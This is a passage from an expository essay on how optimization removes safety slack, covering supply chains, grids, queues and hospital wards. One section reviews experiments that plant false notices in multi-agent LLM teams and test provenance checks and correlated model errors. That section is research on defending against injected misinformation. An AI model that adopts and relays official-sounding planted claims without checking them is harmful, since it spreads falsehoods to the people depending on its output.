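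Firms choosing separately can stop exactly at the edge, but a planner who chose $x$ for everyone would never stop near it, because spending a little more there brings an enormous gain. Each firm needs only one working supplier per input, so when suppliers are dependable, it can spend less on its own links. Links then weaken until they reach the edge, where a slight further weakening can make output fall. As fewer firms manage to produce, the rest earn more, so links become worth maintaining again and the decline stops. New competitors also weaken links, because they lower profits and therefore the reward for reliability. Elliott and colleagues prove that firms end up at the edge across a range of productivity levels, so the result doesn't depend on a coincidence.

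A supply network at the edge of collapse copes well with separate accidents, such as a fire at one factory, because they average out across many firms. But a slight weakening of all links at once, perhaps from tighter credit or a backlog in the commercial courts, stops production until firms can rebuild their relationships. Firms that expect such a shock may still not prepare enough for it, because each gains by leaving the spending to others, even if all might prefer a binding agreement to spend more on these relationships.

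The jump disappears if firms need only one specially made input, or if they can buy from any supplier that is working. It also depends on failures being obvious, as when an aircraft maker has no engines and must stop production. A lender with a wrong credit grade carries on lending, so the model fits an outage at a software supplier better than the spread of inflated bills. The incentive to rely on others to be careful still applies to inflated bills, since a lender has less reason to examine the hospital's bills if it believes the insurer already has.

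### Inventories and timetables

*Resilient-to-Fragile Transition and Excess Volatility in Supply Chain Networks* (Martin, Moran and colleagues, 2026) studies slack in the form of stock. Each firm in the model needs $K$ inputs, none of which can replace another, so its scarcest input limits its output. Stocks spoil over time, and each firm's productivity fluctuates independently. Firms keep a buffer by ordering more than they need for the next period.

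For any given size of shock there is a critical level of inventory. Above it, shortages stay local. Below it, a large economy almost certainly collapses sooner or later, even though no shock ever hits more than one firm. In the limit where goods spoil very fast and firms have many suppliers, the largest tolerable shock is

$$\sigma_c=\frac{\ln h}{2\sqrt{\ln K}},$$

where $\sigma$ is the typical proportional size of the productivity shocks and $h$ is the usable stock as a multiple of the next period's needs. With six inputs and twice the necessary stock, the economy can withstand shocks of about 26 percent. With one and a half times the necessary stock, it can withstand only about 15 percent. A quarter less stock thus removes about 40 percent of the tolerance.

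The collapse arrives after about $\sigma_c/(\sigma-\sigma_c)$ periods, so an economy whose shocks are 10 percent too large lasts about ten periods and one whose shocks are 1 percent too large lasts about a hundred. A firm that trimmed its stock slightly too far could benefit from the savings for years. Output becomes much more volatile as stocks fall toward the critical level, which gives some warning before the boundary is crossed. More stock is not always better, because perishable stock uses up output and, above a certain level, the orders to replenish it can make production oscillate.

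The mathematics of Martin and colleagues supports the claim that thin inventories are dangerous, but not the claim that firms will thin them. They argue in words that competition pushes firms toward the boundary, without modeling the cost of inventories or how firms choose them. Elliott and colleagues do derive what firms choose, but in their model firms choose the reliability of links rather than the level of stock. *May's Instability in Large Economies* (2019) offers anecdotal support for the claim that competition thins inventories, quoting an observer of one supply disruption who said that "manufacturers picked very narrow, optimized supply chains" in the race for quality and low prices.

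Slack in the form of time behaves similarly. Bouchaud (2024), in *The Self-Organized Criticality Paradigm in Economics & Finance*, describes a model in which a task, such as a train's departure, must wait for the slowest of several earlier ones. If $\tau_j$ is the delay of an earlier task $j$ and the timetable includes a time buffer $B$, the new delay is

$$\tau_i=\max\Bigl(0,\ \max_j \tau_j-B\Bigr)+\epsilon_i,$$

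where $\epsilon_i$ is whatever goes wrong locally. Above a critical buffer, delays fade as the timetable absorbs them. Below it, they accumulate without limit.

Operators cut the margin $B$ because a tighter timetable carries more passengers. While $B$ is above the critical value, each cut causes only small and occasional disruptions, which operators take as a sign that they can cut again. Eventually there is a major breakdown, regulators restore the margin, and the cuts can begin again. An insurer that shortened its payment delay from thirty days to twenty and then to ten would be misled in the same way.

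It is not settled how well such models describe actual economies. Bouchaud (2026), in *Non-Equilibrium Economics*, calls them plausible scenarios and says there is no "smoking gun" in the data.

### Designing for the expected shock

Optimization can leave a system fragile even without competition. In *Highly Optimized Tolerance*, Carlson and Doyle study a single designer who plants trees on a grid. A spark lands on the grid, with a known probability for each location, and burns every tree connected to the one it hits. The designer wants to maximize the yield, the average density of trees left afterwards. Planting more trees at random raises the yield until the trees join into one huge stand that a single spark can destroy. Careful planting with firebreaks achieves far higher yields, above 0.9 on a 32-by-32 grid.

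The designer achieves this by putting firebreaks where sparks are common and leaving large unbroken stands where sparks are rare. *Optimal design, robustness, and risk aversion* (Newman, Girvan and Farmer, 2002) solved a continuous version exactly. In two dimensions, the best patch size is proportional to $p^{-2/3}$, where $p$ is the local probability of a spark. If sparks are a thousand times rarer in one area than in another, its patches should be a hundred times larger. This is sensible while the probabilities hold, but if sparks start landing in the quiet area, each one burns a hundred times as much as a spark in the other area. A single tree growing in a firebreak can also let a fire through.

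In this model the optimizer keeps its slack but moves it to wherever past experience indicates it will be useful. An insurer might similarly assign its reviewers to the kinds of claim that produced most of last year's errors. An update to the hospital's billing software could then shift errors into a kind of claim nobody reviews. Carlson and Doyle note that engineers commonly protect against such surprises by accepting a little less than the peak yield. They stress that the model does not represent real forests or any other specific system.

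### Power grids and growing load

In models of power grids, the danger comes from ordinary growth in demand rather than from a change in the shocks, as it does in the forest model. *An initial model for complex dynamics in electric power system blackouts* (Dobson, Carreras and colleagues, 2001) represents growing demand and the forces that offset it. *Complex dynamics of blackouts in power transmission systems* (Carreras, Lynch and colleagues, 2004) presents a fuller version that includes the engineers' response to failures and the addition of generating capacity.

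The OPA family of power grid models runs on two time scales. Each day, lines may fail at random. Power then shifts to other lines, which may overload and fail in turn, and some customers may lose supply. Over the years, demand rises and the operators add capacity. In *Effects of demand control on the complex dynamics* (2020), demand grows by 2 percent a year and generators get an upgrade only when the spare margin has shrunk to a set level. In *Resilience and performance of the power grid* (2020), the upgrade is 4 percent, which demand growth of 2 percent a year would use up in about two years. The simulated grid therefore always operates close to its critical capacity, although nobody in the model decides to remove a margin.

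A claims department could lose its slack in a similar way if software let it handle twice as many bills and the insurer then took on new business until the staff were busy again. Whether this happens depends on what triggers new hiring. A department that hires whenever its backlog passes a limit will always be near that limit, as the grid is.

Blackout records are consistent with these models but don't confirm them. In *Evidence for Self-Organized Criticality in a Time Series*, Carreras, Newman and colleagues (2004) analysed 15 years of North American blackouts and found a power-law tail, meaning that very large blackouts were much more common than they would be under a bell curve. A grid that repeatedly returns to its critical load would produce this pattern. But Carlson and Doyle's forest model also produces power laws without being at a critical point, so the pattern isn't enough to determine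 the cause. *Scale-free cascading failures* (2024) concludes that there is not enough statistical evidence that real grids organize themselves around a critical point.

### Drift in everyday work

*Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997), by the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen, gives the best-known account of how people use up safety margins. Its model has no equations. Work takes place inside three boundaries: bankruptcy, intolerable workload and accidents. Managers cut costs to stay away from bankruptcy, and workers find easier ways to do their jobs to keep the workload tolerable. Both pressures are constant, and together they move the work toward the accident boundary, which is usually the hardest to see.

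Extra layers of protection can make the drift harder to notice. If any one of three safeguards is enough to prevent an accident, neglecting one has no visible effect, so nobody learns from it. Different people may wear down different safeguards, each acting reasonably from their own position, until ordinary variation in the work causes an accident. Rasmussen doubted that widening the margin would help for long, because the same pressures would use it up. He preferred to make the boundary visible and let people practise working near it.

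Automation changes the two pressures unequally. Software does not skip tedious checks out of fatigue, but the pressure to cut costs remains. A program that tries thousands of small changes to a schedule can reach the boundary much faster than a staff that tries a few each year.

### Buffers that exist only on paper

All these models assume that the measured buffer equals the real one. In the inventory model, for example, all the recorded stock is in the warehouse. But an institution usually measures its buffers through proxies, such as the number of claims its staff review or the cash it holds on the last day of the quarter. An optimizer can then meet a requirement set on the proxy while the real buffer shrinks.

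Suppose the insurer requires a person to review every bill that its software flags. The software flags 3,000 bills a month, and 100 of them are wrong. Each reviewer works 150 hours a month, and reviewers catch more errors when they spend longer on each bill. The insurer asks a scheduling program to minimize staff costs while keeping the review rate at 100 percent.

| Reviewers | Minutes per bill | Flagged bills reviewed | Wrong bills stopped | Wrong bills paid |
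|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15 | 100% | 80 | 20 |
| 3 | 9 | 100% | 60 | 40 |
| 1 | 3 | 100% | 20 | 80 |

The program chooses the bottom row. Staff costs fall by 80 percent, the review rate is perfect, and four times as many wrong bills get through. The number of rejected bills also drops from 80 to 20, which the insurer may see as a sign that the hospital's billing has improved and as a reason to cut review further.

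The change could be enough to make errors grow instead of fade. In the earlier example of monthly exchanges, the four institutions corrected half of their errors each month, and errors shrank with a growth factor of 0.9. If all the correction came from reviewers like these, and all four institutions cut them in the same way, they would correct only an eighth of their errors each month. The growth factor would rise to about 1.3, even though every institution could still truthfully report that a person had reviewed every flagged item.

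Optimization tends to find such gaps because real slack costs money. The cheapest arrangement that satisfies a measure will often have little real slack. A wider search finds more of these arrangements, so a better optimizer can leave less slack under an unchanged rule. This is a variation on Goodhart's law in which the optimizer targets something else, usually cost, and only has to keep the measure above a limit.

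Institutions can also count the same buffer several times. Suppose a lender promises emergency credit of 1 million to each of ten hospitals but keeps only 2 million available. The hospitals together report 10 million in reserves. The lender can pay if one or two hospitals need the money, but it can't pay most of them if a fault in shared billing software stops payments to all ten.

How much a buffer can shrink unnoticed depends on how it is measured. If an auditor checks a hospital's cash reserve on random days, the hospital has to hold the reserve nearly all the time, but if the check is always on the last day of the quarter, the hospital can pass by borrowing for one night. Review is harder to measure than cash because the log entry is the same whether or not the reviewer paid attention.

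### More suppliers

Martin and colleagues find that enough alternative suppliers can remove the fragile regime altogether. Suppose firms can choose among $M$ suppliers of each input and always buy from the one with the highest output. An input becomes a problem only when all $M$ have a bad period together. If each has an even chance of one, the expected number of problem inputs is $K/2^M$, which falls below one when

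$$M>\frac{\ln K}{\ln 2}.$$

For ten inputs this gives 3.32, so a firm needs four suppliers of each. The formula is an approximation for large $K$. With ten inputs and four suppliers of each, at least one input is still a problem in almost half of all periods, though stocks can cover a small shortfall. When a firm has far fewer suppliers than the threshold, the largest shock it can tolerate grows roughly in proportion to $\sqrt{M}$.

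The result holds only if suppliers fail independently and firms can switch suppliers before the shortage spreads. Martin and colleagues call both assumptions unrealistic. Four claims models trained on the same data would tend to fail together, so they would provide much less redundancy than four independent models.

It also requires firms to pay for the alternatives, which they may not do. *Risk Propagation in Endogenous Supply Chains* (Titton, 2024) shows that firms diversify too little when their suppliers' risks are correlated. A second supplier adds much less protection when a common cause, such as a hurricane, can stop both. A firm may reasonably decide that this protection isn't worth the price of a second contract, but its customers, who would also have benefited, have no say in the decision.

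In Titton's model, when firms know exactly how risky each original producer is, each firm lowers its own risk, but the supply chain as a whole becomes as fragile as it can be, presumably because the firms all come to depend on the same few safe producers. Institutions that consult the same ranking of AI models might likewise come to depend on the same few models.

In the model of Elliott and colleagues, adding suppliers lowers the critical link strength, below which production collapses, but doesn't eliminate it. When each firm needs two inputs, going from two to three suppliers per input lowers the critical strength from 0.84 to 0.65. Firms can then spend less on each link, and may settle at the new critical level. Having more suppliers protects more reliably when a regulator or customer requires it and also checks that firms maintain the links.

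### Owners who bear the losses

A second reply is that people maintain reserves when they bear the losses themselves, and the theory supports this. The planner in Elliott and colleagues' model keeps the supply network away from the point where a small shock would make it collapse. Titton finds that supply chains would withstand most levels of risk if firms took account of the benefit to their customers. Common ownership could lead firms to do so, as could contracts or penalties that make a firm pay for the harm its failures do to others.

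Making firms pay for the harm they cause is difficult because the harm has to be traceable and their effort observable. If the insurer skimps on review and the lender loses money as a result, the lender would have to prove where the error came from. Elliott and colleagues note that much of the effort that keeps a relationship reliable is hard to observe and even harder to verify, so firms can't easily write it into a contract. An owner also can't lose more than the firm is worth, which may be much less than the damage.

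A subsidy for reliability avoids the need to trace each loss, but a small one may achieve little. In their model, let $\kappa$ be a firm's productivity relative to the cost of maintaining links, and let $\bar\kappa$ be the level above which the network is safe. A subsidy that pays a share $\theta$ of the cost has the same effect as raising productivity to $\kappa/(1-\theta)$. The network therefore leaves the edge only if

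$$\theta>1-\frac{\kappa}{\bar\kappa}.$$

If productivity is 80 percent of the safe level, the subsidy must cover more than 20 percent of the cost. A 10 percent subsidy would increase output and might look like a success, but it would leave the network just as exposed to a small common shock.

### Telling the optimizer to value rare losses

An optimizer cuts slack only if its instructions make that worthwhile. Newman and colleagues gave the forest's designer a different goal, in which large losses count for more than their size. If a fire burns a share $s$ of the forest, the designer values the outcome at

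$$u(s)=\frac{(1-s)^\alpha}{\alpha}.$$

Setting $\alpha=1$ gives the original problem. When $\alpha$ is negative, losing the whole forest is infinitely bad, so the designer divides up the largest stands even where sparks are rare.

The protection lowered the average yield only slightly. On a 128 by 128 grid, the yield fell from 0.904 to 0.900 with $\alpha=-3$ and to 0.888 with $\alpha=-5$, while the risk of losing everything disappeared. This is strong evidence against the idea that efficiency and safety must always conflict, though Newman and colleagues caution that the loss of yield could be larger in other models. They also only conjecture that the new design copes better with damaged firebreaks and unexpected sparks. The conjecture is plausible because smaller stands limit the damage wherever a spark lands.

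For an institution, this approach requires somebody to put a value on losses that may never have happened, including those of other institutions. The optimizer also needs an accurate measure of the slack. The forest's designer can see every firebreak, but a scheduling program may measure the insurer's buffer only by the review rate. If the insurer gave losses more weight, that program would protect the review rate, which is already 100 percent. To make it protect the review itself, the insurer would have to measure how many wrong bills the reviewers stop, for example by planting known errors among the flagged bills, and give the program that number instead.

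## Experiments with networks of AI agents

Researchers who study how mistakes spread among AI agents also plant known errors, and can trace them much further than an insurer could. An agent in these experiments is a program that uses a language model to read messages, choose its next action, and write messages or files for other agents.

### One false notice in six teams

Xie and colleagues, who derived the condition under which errors grow, built teams of three or four agents using six software frameworks for organizing agents. The agents had roles such as manager, programmer and reviewer. The researchers put a plausible but outdated notice about a data source being moved into the standing instructions of the agent that began the work. They tracked the share of agents whose output repeated the notice or relied on it. An agent that mentioned the notice only to reject it did not count.

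In five of the six frameworks, every agent, including any reviewers, had adopted the notice by the end of every run. In the sixth, LangChain, an average of 89 percent of agents had adopted it. The notice spread one agent at a time along chains, and it quickly reached the whole team once a coordinator had it. Where all the agents read one shared conversation, it reached everyone within about three messages.

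How far an error spread depended heavily on where it started. In two frameworks where a coordinator directs several workers, an error that began with the coordinator reached every agent. An error that began with a worker reached 10 percent of agents in one framework and 16 percent in the other, because workers received most of their messages from the coordinator, not from each other.

Xie and colleagues also argue that errors become harder to reverse with time. When they intervened at the second step, the agents had produced one round of work containing the error, and by the sixth step they had produced about four. But a later intervention almost by definition comes after more rounds, so the count shows only that there is more work to correct. It isn't evidence that the agents respond less to correction as time passes.

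The full adoption in five frameworks probably overstates how readily agents accept one another's claims. Developers train language models to follow their standing instructions, so the first agent was likely to accept the notice. In a separate test, the researchers inserted a bare false claim as an ordinary message. It reached the team's final output in at most 12 percent of runs in nearly every setting, but in one framework it did so in 47 percent of runs on multi-step maths problems. When the message sounded official, the figure was between 77 and 100 percent in five frameworks and between 32 and 52 percent in the sixth.

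Messages between institutions are more like official messages than rumours. In the invented example, the lender learns about the hospital's finances from a recognized rating firm's grade, which arrives in a field that the lender's software is designed to read.

### What the fitted rates measure

Xie and colleagues estimated how fast errors spread and how fast agents drop them by running teams of five agents for five rounds, with 20 trials for each arrangement. They then fitted $b$ (the chance that a source passes on the error in a round) and $d$ (the chance that an agent drops it) to the observed curve.

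| Who reads whom | $b$ | $d$ | Share of agents reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| A coordinator and four workers read each other | 0.67 | 0.000 | 100% |
| Each agent reads only the one before it | 0.92 | 0.005 | 92% |
| The same chain, with some links back | 0.85 | 0.020 | 82% |
| Everyone reads everyone | 0.37 | 0.025 | 98% |

Errors can still spread through the last arrangement when $b$ is low, because each agent has four sources. If all four have the error, an agent picks it up in the next round with probability $1-(1-0.37)^4$, or 84 percent.

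The agents in these trials spread a random codeword with no meaning. It wasn't true or false, so they had no reason to drop it. A correction rate near zero therefore shows that agents keep copying a harmless string, but it is weak evidence of whether they would correct a false claim.

The researchers also fitted the two rates to runs with actual false claims, where $b$ ranged from 0.22 to 0.99 and $d$ never rose above 0.02. Two frameworks with the same coordinator-and-workers arrangement had $b$ values of 0.22 and 0.47, so the shape of a network alone doesn't determine the rate. The researchers had worded the claims to be convincing, and an error can reach a whole team of three or four in a few messages, which leaves little of the curve to fit. Using any of these numbers in a model of insurers and lenders would be a mistake.

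### Tracing where a claim came from

Xie and colleagues then added a program that checks each message between agents before delivering it. The program splits the message into individual claims and records where each came from and whether it has been confirmed. It passes on claims that follow from confirmed ones, and returns claims that contradict confirmed ones to the sender with the conflicting evidence. Depending on its settings, it either forwards the remaining claims with a warning or first checks them against a store of reference facts.

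Averaged over three frameworks, this kept the false claim out of the final output in 89 percent of runs in the fastest mode and 94 percent in the strictest. Telling agents to review their own messages before sending them kept it out in 32 percent. The fastest mode was less reliable in some cases, and succeeded in only 58 percent of runs in one combination of framework and message type. The strictest mode processed 2.7 times as much text as the fastest to gain five percentage points.

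One version of the program could still detect false claims but could not block them or send them back. It kept the error out in 3 percent of runs, about the same as with no protection, while processing nearly five times as much text as an unprotected team. An insurer has much the same arrangement if its software flags suspicious bills but still pays them.

How far the result applies to metrics depends on the reference facts, which the researchers had assembled themselves and which let the program look up what was true. An inflated hospital bill might well pass because it resembles earlier accepted bills, and the record of its origin would correctly show that it came from the hospital.

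### Chains in which errors shrink

Errors that agents make on their own can behave quite differently from planted ones. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) studied hallucinations, which are fluent statements that the facts do not support. They ran 500 chains of two or three agents on ten topics, such as photosynthesis, the Roman Empire and black holes. Each agent read the question and all earlier answers, then wrote its own.

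The researchers split every answer into claims and scored it from 0 (fully supported) to 1 (unsupported), partly by comparing it with reference facts and partly by asking a language model. Their amplification factor is the last agent's score divided by the first agent's, so a value below 1 means errors shrank.

| Chain length | First score | Last score | Amplification | Factual accuracy, first to last |
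|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two agents | 0.413 | 0.345 | 0.84 | 0.795 to 0.790 |
| Three agents | 0.422 | 0.272 | 0.64 | 0.789 to 0.769 |

Jamshidi and colleagues also followed individual claims from one agent to the next. The next agent corrected 35 percent of them, weakened 19 percent, kept 21 percent as errors and made 7 percent worse. It also deleted some claims and mistakenly corrected a few that had been right, which helps explain why accuracy fell slightly even as the hallucination score improved.

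Part of the improvement may come from the choice of models. The average scores for the three models match the average scores for the three positions, so GPT-5.3 seems to have always gone first, DeepSeek-V3 second and Llama 3 third. Llama 3 might write answers that score better. In a separate comparison of six orders, the final score (lower is better) was best, at about 0.26, when Llama 3 went last, and worst, at 0.34, when GPT-5.3 went last. Even 0.34 is better than the 0.42 that GPT-5.3 scored when it answered first, so passing the answer along does appear to help. Some of this gain comes from revising the answer, since a single model that revised its own answer improved from 0.42 to 0.37.

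Differences in what the agents could check most likely explain why errors shrank in this experiment but took over whole teams in the other. All three models had been trained on a lot of text about photosynthesis, so each could check an earlier answer against what it had learned. In the other experiment, no agent could tell from its training whether a particular data source had moved. The hospital's bills are more like the data source than like photosynthesis. Only the hospital's records can show whether last Tuesday's patient had the costlier condition, so an insurer's model couldn't determine this from its training, even if that included every medical textbook.

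### What a coordinator changes

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) is the largest comparison of ways to organize agents. It covers 260 combinations of model, task and arrangement, and each arrangement had the same total computing budget. In the "independent" arrangement, several agents worked on the same task without communicating, and a program joined their outputs without comparing them. In the centralized arrangement, a coordinator divided the work and checked the results.

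They report that independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times and centrally coordinated ones only 4.4 times. These figures estimate, from the records of each run, how much extra work coordination failures caused, not how many answers were wrong. Independent agents failed 63 percent of the tasks, about 1.2 times the 53 percent that a single agent failed. Centrally coordinated teams failed 54 percent. Once the researchers had accounted for other features of the teams, the amplification figure had no significant relationship with success. Independent agents also exchange no messages, so their figure of 17.2 can't be evidence that errors spread from one agent to another.

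The same work provides better evidence that checking helps. When agents examined one another's results, factual errors were 23 percent less common on average than with a single agent, while independent agents made about 5 percent more. The teams still completed no more tasks overall, because checking used part of a fixed budget. Centralized teams needed almost four times as many steps as a single agent.

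Whether central coordination helped depended on the task. It raised the success rate from 35 to 63 percent on financial analysis, which divides naturally into parts, but cut it from 57 to 28 percent on a planning game in which each step depends on the one before. A check that took no resources from the work would have given better results, but institutions seldom have one.

Together with the planted notice, these results show that a coordinator can stop workers' mistakes but passes its own to the whole team. Suppose one coordinator and three workers are each equally likely to start an error, and that a coordinator's error reaches the whole team while a worker's reaches 10 percent of it. The average error then reaches $(100+3\times10)/4 = 32.5$ percent of the team. A supervisor who saw mainly workers' errors would estimate about 10 percent. A rating firm that supplies many lenders is in a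 similar position to the coordinator, except that it has no duty to check what the lenders do.

### Different models, the same mistakes

Agents can correct one another only if they make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared how more than 350 models answered multiple-choice questions and measured how often two models chose the same wrong option when both were wrong. On one test with three wrong options per question, this happened 60 percent of the time, compared with the 33 percent expected from random choice. Models from the same company shared wrong answers more often. More accurate models did too, even when they came from different companies, so better models will not automatically be more independent checkers.

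The models in these comparisons answered separately, so their agreement is a form of common exposure, presumably through similar training data and methods, rather than herding. In herding, an agent gives up its own view to follow the others, which could increase agreement further when models see each other's answers.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, worked out what such agreement does to a panel. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. If $k$ judges have an average correlation of $\bar\phi$ between their errors, the panel is worth

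$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\phi}$$

independent votes. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, that is 2.2 votes. Adding more judges of the same kind could never raise it above $1/0.391$, or 2.6. All nine were wrong together on 51 of 1,000 items, when independent judges would have been wrong together on fewer than one. Even when the panel was unanimous, it was right only 91 percent of the time.

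People did better on Kohli's measure, with between 4.0 and 5.8 effective votes on three sets of questions. But the comparison is biased in their favor, because the "right" answer was whatever most of 100 human annotators had chosen, so a mistake that most people share would not be counted. *The Oracle's Fingerprint (2026)* makes a similar comparison for forecasts. The errors of three models on 568 questions had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. The human range comes from earlier research with other questions, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but the gap is large enough that some of it is probably real.

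A majority vote among models can be less accurate than the best single model. For 98 percent of the questions in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law? (2026)*, at least one of 15 models chose the right answer. A majority vote was right on only 84 percent, while the best single model was right on over 90 percent. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time, so the wrong answer often looked like a consensus.

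Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers on competition mathematics and found that all of them failed on 17 of the 330 problems, or 5.2 percent. A standard statistical model, fitted to how often each pair failed together, predicted 2.3 percent. Measuring pairs can thus understate how often every model fails at once, which is the worrying case for a regulator. With only 17 such problems, a few errors in the answer key would change the estimate noticeably. The models may also have given different wrong answers, in which case comparing the answers would have shown that something was wrong.

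Buying the second model from a different company may help less than it seems. If two checkers wrongly accept false claims at rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, and their errors have correlation $\rho$, then both accept a false claim with probability

$$p_1p_2+\rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

Suppose two checkers each accept a fifth of false claims. If the correlation between their errors is 0.36, both accept 9.8 percent of false claims. Reducing the correlation to 0.26 lowers this only to 8.2 percent, while halving each checker's error rate and keeping the correlation at 0.36 lowers it to 4.2 percent.

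*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) found this pattern in 15 openly available models. When the researchers read the models' judgments from their internal activity, pairing models from different families reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but joint acceptance of false claims fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent. Joint acceptance rose slightly when they read the same activity in another way. An insurer choosing a second model should probably consider its accuracy on the insurer's own claims before considering who made it.

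Gorbett and colleagues also describe a way to find some shared errors without knowing the right answers. A tester separately submits a claim and its opposite to two models. If both models accept both claims, they have made the same mistake, since one of the claims must be false. An insurer could submit the same patient record twice, with incompatible diagnoses, and see whether both bills pass. The test misses cases where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, and models that have learned to be consistent mostly make errors of this kind.

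Kim, Garg and colleagues came closest to an experiment with separate institutions when they simulated a job market. Each firm used a model to rank the same applicants from their résumés, and interviewed the top quarter. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, only $0.75^{20}$, or 0.3 percent, of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20 percent got none, even though the firms had no links to one another. But if all 20 firms had judged everyone perfectly, they would have picked the same quarter, and 75 percent would have got no interview. The simulation therefore shows that the models agree, but not how often they agree on the wrong people.

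### Testing a cascade of proxy errors

The team experiments differ from linked institutions in ways that could make them either overstate or understate the risk. One researcher wrote the instructions for every agent, and the agents shared a task. An insurer has its own money at stake and a reason to distrust the hospital, so it may catch errors that a cooperative teammate would let through. But the agents that accepted the false notice gained nothing from it, whereas an inflated bill raises the hospital's revenue, and the better grade that follows may also please the lender's sales staff. Agents might be more likely to keep a falsehood when it is profitable.

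A better test would let the error arise from optimization instead of planting it. Four separate groups could each run one institution from the invented ring, with their own models and private instructions. The experimenters would generate the patients and borrowers, and only they would know what care each patient received and who could repay. Each group would see its own proxy, such as billed revenue or predicted loss, adjust its system every simulated week, and earn real money based on its proxy score. The experimenters would record how far each proxy moved away from the goal it was meant to measure.

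The experimenters would also have to show that one failure caused another. A simulated economy makes this easier because they can copy it. When the hospital's bills begin to overstate its care, they would make several copies of all four institutions and change one thing in each.

| Change in the copy | If the hospital's error caused the lender's | If both share a faulty model |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the hospital's bills with accurate ones | Lender recovers | Lender stays wrong |
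| Give the lender an unrelated model | Lender probably stays wrong | Lender recovers |
| Change nothing | Lender stays wrong | Lender stays wrong |

Each copy would need many runs, since the models' answers vary by chance. Real failures might also have both causes, and then each change would only partly help.

The experimenters would also vary other conditions at random between economies. Some economies would exchange outputs every simulated day and others every month, with the same number of reviewers. Groups in only some economies would be able to cut their reviewers and cash reserves to raise their scores. Comparing these economies with the rest would directly test whether optimization removes slack, provided the experimenters measured how many wrong bills the reviewers stopped. Repeating the experiment with people in place of the models would show whether agents follow one another more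 readily than human staff do.

If cascades occurred in 30 percent of the fast economies and 10 percent of the slow ones, the experimenters would need about 62 of each for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. Paying four groups of people to run each economy would be expensive. Software could adjust the systems for much less, but nobody's job or bonus would be at risk, so the experimenters would learn less about how managers respond to a good score.

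A hospital and an insurer could run a smaller experiment by sending invented patient records through test versions of the systems they already use. They would have doctors independently decide what billing each record justified, then count how many overstated bills the insurer's model accepted. Neither would need to reveal its rules to the other. This would measure $b$ for one real link, which an experiment with agents passing around a codeword can't do.

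## Field data on buffers

Hospitals, manufacturers, banks and stock exchanges sometimes run short of slack, and many keep detailed records when they do. Researchers can use these records to study whether a lack of slack causes sudden failure, whether institutions weaken a buffer in practice once it is measured under a rule, and whether buffers work when needed. Researchers can't assign slack at random, so the reliability of their findings depends heavily on how they isolate its effect.

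### Waiting times near full capacity

Queueing theory predicts trouble well before an institution runs out of capacity. Suppose one reviewer at the invented insurer spends ten minutes on an average bill, and both the arrivals and the review times vary at random. Let $\rho$ be the reviewer's utilization, the share of working time spent on bills, and let $p_n$ be the share of time with $n$ bills on the desk. In the long run, the pile grows from $n$ to $n+1$ bills as often as it shrinks back again. Bills arrive at $\rho$ times the rate at which the reviewer can finish them, so $p_{n+1}=\rho\,p_n$, and the average pile is $\rho/(1-\rho)$ bills. A new bill has to wait for that pile:

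$$\text{average wait}=\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\times 10\text{ minutes}.$$

The same ratio gives the time needed to recover from an interruption. If the reviewer is ill for a day, a fraction $\rho$ of a day's work piles up, and afterwards only $1-\rho$ of each day is free to clear it.

| Utilization | Average wait | Working days to catch up after one lost day |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 minutes | 1 |
| 80% | 40 minutes | 4 |
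| 90% | 1.5 hours | 9 |
| 95% | 3.2 hours | 19 |
| 99% | 16.5 hours | 99 |

Raising utilization from 90 to 95 percent lets the system handle less than 6 percent more bills but doubles both the wait and the recovery time. A manager who has raised utilization from 50 to 80 percent without much harm could easily misjudge the effect of a further increase.

The wait comes from irregularity as well as high utilization. If a bill arrived exactly every eleven minutes and took exactly ten to review, no bill would ever wait, although the reviewer would be busy 91 percent of the time. Sharing the work also shortens the wait. At 90 percent utilization, two reviewers who take bills from one pile cut the average wait from 90 minutes to 43, and ten cut it to about 7. No single level of utilization is therefore safe for every institution.

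Bouchaud gives a more general version of the result. If a system returns to normal at rate $\kappa$ after random disturbances of size $\sigma$, its fluctuations have variance $\sigma^2/2\kappa$ and its recovery time is about $1/\kappa$. Both grow without limit as $\kappa$ falls towards zero, so unusually slow recovery from small upsets can be a warning. But they grow smoothly, so something else must break to cause a sudden failure.

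### Crowded hospital wards

In hospitals, one buffer may be the staff's ability to compensate. *Stress on the Ward* (Kuntz, Mennicken and Scholtes, 2013) describes several buffers that a ward uses during a surge. Planners usually aim for an average occupancy of 85 to 90 percent, which leaves some beds free. Managers can call in temporary staff or cancel planned operations at short notice, while doctors and nurses work harder and give priority to the sickest patients. Once these buffers run out, staff begin to cut corners even with seriously ill patients, and stress causes them to make more mistakes. Deaths should therefore stay flat as occupancy increases, then rise past some point.

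Kuntz and colleagues looked for that point in the records of 82,280 patients in 256 departments of 83 German hospitals, from 2004 and 2005. All the patients had one of six dangerous conditions, such as stroke, pneumonia or a heart attack. For each day of a patient's first week, the researchers related the chance of dying to the highest occupancy the patient had experienced so far. They adjusted for age, other illnesses, the season, the day of the week and the department.

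The study found no significant relationship between occupancy and deaths until occupancy reached about 92.5 percent, above which deaths rose steeply. About 17 percent of the patients experienced occupancy above that level, and 541 of them died. In the model, crowding accounts for 78 of those deaths, or one in seven.

If crowded wards send their healthier patients home early, the ones who remain will be sicker on average. To account for this, the researchers counted discharged patients as having survived the week. A different statistical method put the turning point at 92.4 percent. The researchers can't fully rule out that busy periods bring in sicker patients in ways the records miss. The 95 percent confidence interval for the turning point runs from 88.9 to 96.0 percent, so a manager who aimed for 92 percent could not be sure of staying below the turning point.

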